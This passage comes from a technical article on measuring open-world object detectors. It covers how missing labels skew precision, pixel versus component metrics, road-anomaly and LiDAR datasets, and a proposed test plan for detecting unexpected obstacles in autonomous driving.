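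Missing labels also distort unknown precision, because a correct flag on an unlabelled object counts as a false positive. Suppose five of the eight flagged "empty" boxes in the original example cover unlabelled traffic cones. The true precision is then 25/28, or 89%, but the team reports 71%. Finding more unlabelled objects therefore lowers a system's measured precision, and the same error affects average precision.

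*Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) still reports unknown precision on MS-COCO, on the grounds that missing labels affect both of the detectors compared, so their relative scores remain informative. This is reasonable if the two detectors find similar objects, but not if one is especially good at finding the kinds of objects that annotators skipped.

Unknown recall suffers less, because an unlabelled object is missing from both the objects found and the total. But annotators probably label conspicuous objects first, and those are easier to detect. COCO-Open, the more fully labelled version of COCO-Mixed, gives an idea of the effect. The figures from Zhang and colleagues show the unknown recall of the same detectors on both:

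| Method | COCO-Mixed | COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% |
| HYP-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1% | 39.2% |

Recall fell by 4 to 11 points for every method, and HYP-OW dropped from first place to third. A difference of a point or two between methods on a sparsely labelled test therefore means little.

Because of this problem, Zhou and colleagues reported only unknown recall on PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO. They measured average precision on a dataset in which every object has a label, so a flagged box that matches no unknown object is a real error. For this they reorganised GraspNet-1Billion, a collection of cluttered scenes made for teaching robots to grasp things. Of its 88 object classes, 28 are known, and the largest test has 60 unknown classes in 38,912 images.

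Their own detector, Openset RCNN, had an unknown average precision of 48.5% on that test, compared with 44.9% for PROSER, an open-set classification method, and 35.1% for OpenDet. PROSER and OpenDet had tied on a mix of PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO images with 60 unknown classes, each with an unknown recall of 12.8%. The full labels made it possible to measure false detections too, but the scenes were also different, so the new metric may not explain the whole gap between PROSER and OpenDet.

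A tabletop with 88 kinds of object is much easier to label completely than a street. The GraspNet results are a good way to compare methods without labelling errors, but they don't predict performance on a road.

A team with street images can correct its measured precision by hand. Suppose a check raises 1,000 flags and 300 match a labelled unknown object, for a precision of 30%. The team draws 100 of the 700 unmatched flags at random and finds that 40 contain a real unknown object. That suggests about 280 of the 700 are correct, which raises the precision to about 58%.

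### A minimum set of numbers

A result is usable if it includes at least the following:

- **Settings:** the confidence threshold, the rule for choosing γ, the IoU for matching and the maximum number of boxes per image. Lee and colleagues used confidence thresholds of 0.57 for PASCAL-VOC and 0.40 for BDD100K, while Montoya and colleagues used 0.25 for RT-DETR.
- **Accuracy on known classes:** the mAP of the original detector and of the complete system, in which a wrongly flagged car no longer counts as a detected car. In the tests of NAN-SPOT, raising the threshold below which a box could become "unknown" steadily raised unknown recall and lowered mAP, so either figure alone could be made to look good.
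- **The fate of every unknown object:** the shares that the system flags, gives a known-class name or leaves without a box, with the number of objects. Near and far unknowns need separate figures.
- **False alarms:** the number per image on ordinary images, and unknown precision with the numbers of known and unknown objects in the test. The team should also state whether it labelled every unknown object.
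- **Separation of boxes:** AUROC and FPR95, with the numbers of ID and OOD detections. These allow comparison with published checks and show whether a better score could still help.

With the 1,000 known objects included, the results for the example would list 20 unknown objects flagged, 10 given a known-class name and 70 without a box, along with 58 false alarms and an unknown precision of 26%. The FPR95 of 30% would be listed last, because even a perfect check could raise unknown recall only from 20% to 30%.

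## Testing on driving scenes

The metrics in the previous section give every unknown object the same weight. In driving, a tyre in the vehicle's lane matters far more than a bench behind a fence, and a correct flag can still come too late. A test on driving scenes must therefore record where each object is and how far away it is when the system first flags it.

The table shows the stopping distance of a car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². It also shows how tall a 30 cm box at that distance appears in the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

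| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of the box in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 42 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 20 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 63 m | 9 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 92 m | 7 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 145 m | 4 pixels |

Objects in road datasets are larger than this on average. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) reports that obstacles in its own road photographs cover 0.10% of the image on average, which would be a patch of about 30 by 30 pixels in a 1280 by 720 image.

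Driving also produces continuous video. At ten frames a second, a camera delivers 36,000 images an hour, so one false alarm per thousand images means 36 an hour, or one every 1.4 km at 50 km/h. Braking for each would annoy passengers and could cause rear-end collisions, but ignoring real obstacles is also dangerous. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite US figures in which road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

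### Why BDD100K with MS-COCO is a weak stand-in

The driving half of the VOS benchmark takes its known objects from BDD100K and its unknown objects from MS-COCO photographs. A photograph of a banana on a kitchen counter includes no road or approaching vehicle, so it can't show whether a method would flag an object in time or whether the object would matter to a driver. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add in *OoDIS* that such a test measures how well a method finds OOD data rather than OOD objects.

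Good results on this pairing also don't carry over reliably to roads. VOS clearly beat the plain energy score on the pairing, but it drew boxes around few unknown objects in the road test by Ilyas and colleagues. Its AP for unknown objects on RoadObstacle was 1.4%, against 11.3% for an ordinary detector whose boxes all counted as "unknown". On Lost and Found, another set of road hazards, VOS scored 2.1% and the ordinary detector 5.4%.

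### The dedicated datasets

*Lost and Found* (2016) presented more than 2,000 stereo images of lost cargo and other small hazards, with a label for every hazard pixel. The cameras and streets resemble those of Cityscapes, a German street dataset whose 19 classes serve as the known classes in most of these tests. Lost and Found also labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although both belong to known Cityscapes classes. Chan and colleagues removed the affected images and some invalid labels, which reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043.

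*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) also evaluates methods pixel by pixel. One part is a relabeled subset of Lost and Found. For another part, the developers pasted objects from PASCAL-VOC into Cityscapes scenes, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023). Pasting gives exact labels with little effort, but a method might score well by detecting traces of the pasting.

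The two parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan define their targets differently. RoadAnomaly21 covers anything outside the Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the image. RoadObstacle21 covers only objects on the road surface, known or unknown. The second definition avoids arguments over whether a van counts as a car and is closer to what a planner needs. OoDIS adds a separate mask and box for each object in both parts and in the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes.

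For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched ordinary driving recordings for objects instead of placing them on roads. An object qualified only if it blocked, or was about to block, a possible path of the vehicle and was either from an uncommon class or an unusual example of a common one. STU, the newest of these datasets, uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

| Test set | Unit of label | Test size | Origin of the unknowns | Main metrics |
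|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Pixel | 1,203 images | Placed on roads | Pixel AP, component F1 |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found part | Pixel | 275 images | Placed on roads | Pixel AP |
| Fishyscapes, Static part | Pixel | 1,000 images | Pasted into street scenes | Pixel AP |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Pixel | 100 images | Photographs from the web | Pixel AP, component F1 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Pixel | 327 images, plus 85 at night or in extreme weather | Placed on roads | Pixel AP, component F1 |
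| OoDIS | Object mask and box | 787 images | Combines three of the sets above | Mask AP, box AP |
| CODA | Box | 1,500 images | Met in ordinary driving | Average recall |
| STU | LiDAR point and object | 8,022 scans | Mostly placed on roads | Point AP, panoptic quality |

A test set with many images may cover few scenes. Chan and colleagues count only 13 scenes in the Lost and Found test set, because most of its images are frames from the same videos. RoadAnomaly21 has a twelfth as many images, but each shows a different place.

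CODA has the most natural objects, though the search that found them was selective. Li and colleagues removed the laser points on the ground, grouped nearby remaining points into clusters, and drew a box around each cluster in the camera image. They discarded boxes that a segmentation model classified as background and boxes that a detector recognised as common objects. This left about a tenth of the million scenes in the largest source, and people kept 1,057 of them.

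On a smaller source with independent labels, the same procedure found only 45% of large objects and 24% of medium-sized ones at an IoU of 0.5. The objects it missed are probably not random. It can discard a flat piece of debris along with the ground points, and it can also discard anything that the segmentation model mistakes for road. A camera-based detector is likely to miss these objects too.

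CODA uses recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, because many ordinary objects in the images have no label. The number of boxes a detector outputs strongly affects the result. RetinaNet reached 11.9% with about 86 boxes per image, while another detector trained on the same data, Cascade R-CNN, reached 8.3% with about 21. When both were limited to ten boxes per image, RetinaNet reached 5.4% and Cascade R-CNN 5.5%. The best result in 2022 was 12.8%, from a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K.

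### Pixels, components and separate objects

Suppose an image contains two unknown objects, a cow of 40,000 pixels and a tyre of 400. A method that marks the whole cow and misses the tyre finds 99% of the unknown pixels but only half of the hazards. Pixel AP, which is computed from a ranking of every pixel in the test set, has the same bias towards large objects.

Chan and colleagues correct for this by counting components, which are connected regions of unknown pixels. For a labelled component k, let P be all the predicted regions that touch it and A the pixels of all the other labelled components. The match is

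sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Because the sIoU leaves out A, one prediction may cover two neighbouring objects without penalty. If two boxes of 100 pixels each lie close together and a single predicted region covers both, plus 10 pixels of road, the ordinary IoU for each box is 100/210, or 0.48, while the sIoU is 100/110, or 0.91.

A labelled component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise as missed (FN). A predicted region is a false positive (FP) if the share of its pixels that lie on labelled components is at most τ. The final score is

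F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FN + FP)

averaged over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75. The cow and the tyre now count equally.

The two kinds of metric can lead to different choices. The table compares three methods on RoadObstacle21, which has 388 labelled components in 327 images. The last two columns use τ = 0.5.

| Method | Pixel AP | Component F1 | Components missed | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
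| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 40.2% | 131 | 586 |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 40.4% | 185 | 363 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 54.2% | 177 | 158 |

Road inpainting, which reconstructs the road and compares the result with the real image, has the lowest pixel AP but misses the fewest obstacles. Maximised entropy, which trains a network to give uncertain predictions on images of other objects, has a pixel AP of 85% but misses 46% of the components. These methods date from 2021 or earlier, but the comparison is still a good reason to ask for counts of missed and false regions.

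Newer methods have much better pixel results. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a pixel AP of 93.1%, against 70.6% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The AUROC rose only from 99.39% to 99.42%, because it has little room to improve when nearly every pixel is road, building or sky.

Scoring by component still can't show whether a method has separated the animals in a herd. When Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled RoadAnomaly21 for OoDIS, its 262 components became 739 objects. Their mask AP requires a separate prediction for each object and gives every object the same weight, whatever its size. The average can still hide differences in how well a method handles large and small objects. UGainS, which uses uncertain pixels to prompt a general segmentation model, had an overall mask AP of 25.2%, against 13.7% for Mask2Anomaly, but Mask2Anomaly led by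 32.2% to 17.4% on objects over 10,000 pixels.

Another difficulty is that converting masks to boxes can magnify small errors. If a 20 by 20 pixel mask is perfect except for one stray pixel ten columns to the right, its IoU is still above 0.99. But the box around it grows to 30 by 20 pixels, and the box's IoU falls to 0.67. On RoadObstacle21, UGainS had an AP of 27.2% for masks and 8.1% for boxes.

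### Painted objects and untuned open-vocabulary detectors

SynOE-OD, the method by Ilyas and colleagues that trains a detector on objects painted into street scenes, has the highest box results on OoDIS. They asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual on a street and got a list of 90, from alligators to cardboard. For each edit, they gave Stable Diffusion a name from the list and an enlarged crop of the image, which helped the new object blend into the scene. The resulting nuImages training set had 10,702 images, containing 15,604 painted objects and 82,197 known ones.

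In one comparison, correcting the boxes with GroundingDINO raised AP on RoadObstacle from 1.3% to 46.9%. Leaving 2,741 painted objects in the images without a label lowered AP on RoadAnomaly from 26.0% to 20.0%, because the detector learned to treat them as background.

The table gives box AP on OoDIS in percent. The second row is GroundingDINO without any tuning, using a combination of several text prompts.

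| Method | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| GroundingDINO, untuned | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD, small DETR-style detector | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| SynOE-OD, large DETR-style detector | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD, GroundingDINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Untuned GroundingDINO does surprisingly well, matching the small detector trained on painted objects on RoadObstacle21, and a team could try it in an afternoon. Tuning helps most on Fishyscapes. The name given to the extra class matters even after tuning. Using "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised GroundingDINO's AP on RoadAnomaly from 21.4% to 26.9%, but lowered it on Lost and Found from 27.4% to 25.7%.

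Detectors still perform much worse on small objects. On RoadObstacle21, the large detector had an AP of 90.2% for large objects and 47.4% for those under 32 by 32 pixels. On RoadAnomaly21, the best version had an AP of 64.2% for large objects and 7.4% for small ones. The 30 cm box in the stopping-distance table would count as small at speeds of 50 km/h or more.

The length of training also affects the results. Over four passes through the data, the small detector's mAP on known classes rose from about 34% to 41%, while its AP on Lost and Found fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. A team that copies this method needs a separate set of real unknown objects to choose the stopping point.

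AP is also a poor guide to how well a detector would work in everyday use. On RoadObstacle, for example, the small detector produced 471 false boxes in only 412 images, which at ten frames a second would mean about eleven false boxes every second. A stricter threshold would remove many of them, along with some real obstacles, and only a test on ordinary driving can show whether any threshold is acceptable.

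### What LiDAR adds

LiDAR measures depth, which can help distinguish a real box from a flat picture of one that looks the same to a camera. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded the STU dataset with a 128-beam LiDAR sensor and eight cameras to test how well LiDAR finds unknown objects. They placed chairs, buckets, surfboards and other objects on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic, and added two sequences with objects found on public roads. The labels extend to 150 m, but the scoring covers only the first 50 m because the main training dataset has no labels beyond that. According to the stopping-distance table, 50 m is enough to stop from 50 km/h but not from 80 km/h.

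The method with the strongest published result scores much better on points than on whole objects. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) created unknowns for training by lifting patches of road points into irregular bumps. They also trained a small module to correct the score for differences between common and rare classes. On the STU test set, their method reached an AUROC of 99.3% and a point AP of 61.3%, compared with a point AP of 5.2% for the best earlier method, but it found only 25.6% of the unknown objects at an IoU of 0.5.

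The imbalance between known and unknown points explains much of this. A scan has around 100,000 points, and only a few dozen belong to unknown objects. At the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown points, the method wrongly flags 3.3% of the known ones, or roughly 3,300 per scan. This rate is called FPR95 in LiDAR and pixel benchmarks, with the roles of known and unknown reversed from the box benchmarks. If a scan has 50 unknown points, only about 1.4% of the flagged points would belong to unknown objects.

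Recall alone would be misleading here. The maximum-logit baseline had slightly higher recall (26.1%) than the new method, but its published scores imply about 89 false objects for every correct one, compared with about 1.5 for the new method. The new method's recall was also twice as high on the validation sequences (50.5%) as on the test sequences, so results from a handful of streets can differ greatly from results on others.

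Both studies scored scans individually, although STU consists of sequences. They therefore do not measure how long a real object stays flagged as the car approaches, or how quickly a false detection disappears.

### A documented failure

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more that Waymo disclosed later. Nobody was injured. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by the end of December 2024.

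In the record's only statement about perception, Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. The field for the cause reads "not reported". The recall therefore doesn't prove that a detector failed to detect an unknown object. The record doesn't establish whether the system missed the barriers, misjudged them, or detected them correctly and drove on, or whether chains and gates were on its class list.

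According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo vehicles on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Better detection wouldn't have fixed this, because the problem was how the vehicles responded.

### A test plan for a driving detector

The list of test objects should start with what the vehicle could plausibly meet on its routes, such as lost cargo, tyres, branches, animals, fallen cones, and a chain or gate across the lane. Thin barriers should be a separate group, because a box around a chain contains mostly background. The list should also include things the vehicle should not brake for, such as shadows, steam, wet patches, a drifting plastic bag and a litter bin on the pavement. The bin is still an unknown object, so the team should record separately whether the system flags it and whether the vehicle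 brakes for it.

To measure how far away a detector first flags an unknown object, a test team drives towards each object on a closed road and records the distance of the first flag. The results are grouped into bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–100 and 100–150 m, whose upper limits roughly match the stopping distances for 50, 80, 100 and 130 km/h. LiDAR or the object's surveyed position can supply the true distance. Each approach counts as one trial, however many frames it contains. With 50 approaches per band and a recall of 80%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. Some approaches should use a known object of the same size as a baseline.

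A single flagged frame is weak evidence, so the system might require flags on the same object in at least three of five consecutive frames. If false flags occurred independently in 5% of frames, the chance of a false alarm in any five frames would be about 0.1%. A real object flagged in 80% of frames would pass 94% of the time, and one flagged in 60% of frames would pass 68% of the time. But real errors are not independent, since a reflection that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. The team should therefore measure the rule's effect on video instead of calculating it.

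Waiting for the third flag also leaves less distance for stopping. At ten frames a second, the third flag comes 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 80 km/h travels up to 9 m in that time. The first flag therefore has to come at 72 m instead of 63 m.

Measuring false alarms requires long recordings of ordinary driving, on the intended routes and in all the expected weather. Reviewers need to check only the alarms, so nobody has to label every frame. The report should give false flags per hour, false flags in the vehicle's path per hour, and unnecessary braking per 1,000 km. A 100 km drive without an alarm shows very little. If there is no unnecessary braking in 3,000 km, the true rate is probably below one per 1,000 km, at 95% confidence.

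The two recalls are a reason to test the planner separately from the detector. In a simulator or on a closed track, the team can feed the planner a perfect flag with the object's correct position, see whether the car slows, steers or stops in time, and then repeat the run with the real detector. If the car fails with the perfect flag, the fault is in the vehicle's response. If it fails only with the real detector, the team should be able to tell from the log whether the object had no box, had a box without a flag, or lost its flag before the persistence rule was met. The test also needs false flags, fed in at the rate measured on ordinary roads, because a planner that stops safely for a real tyre may also stop in the fast lane for a shadow.
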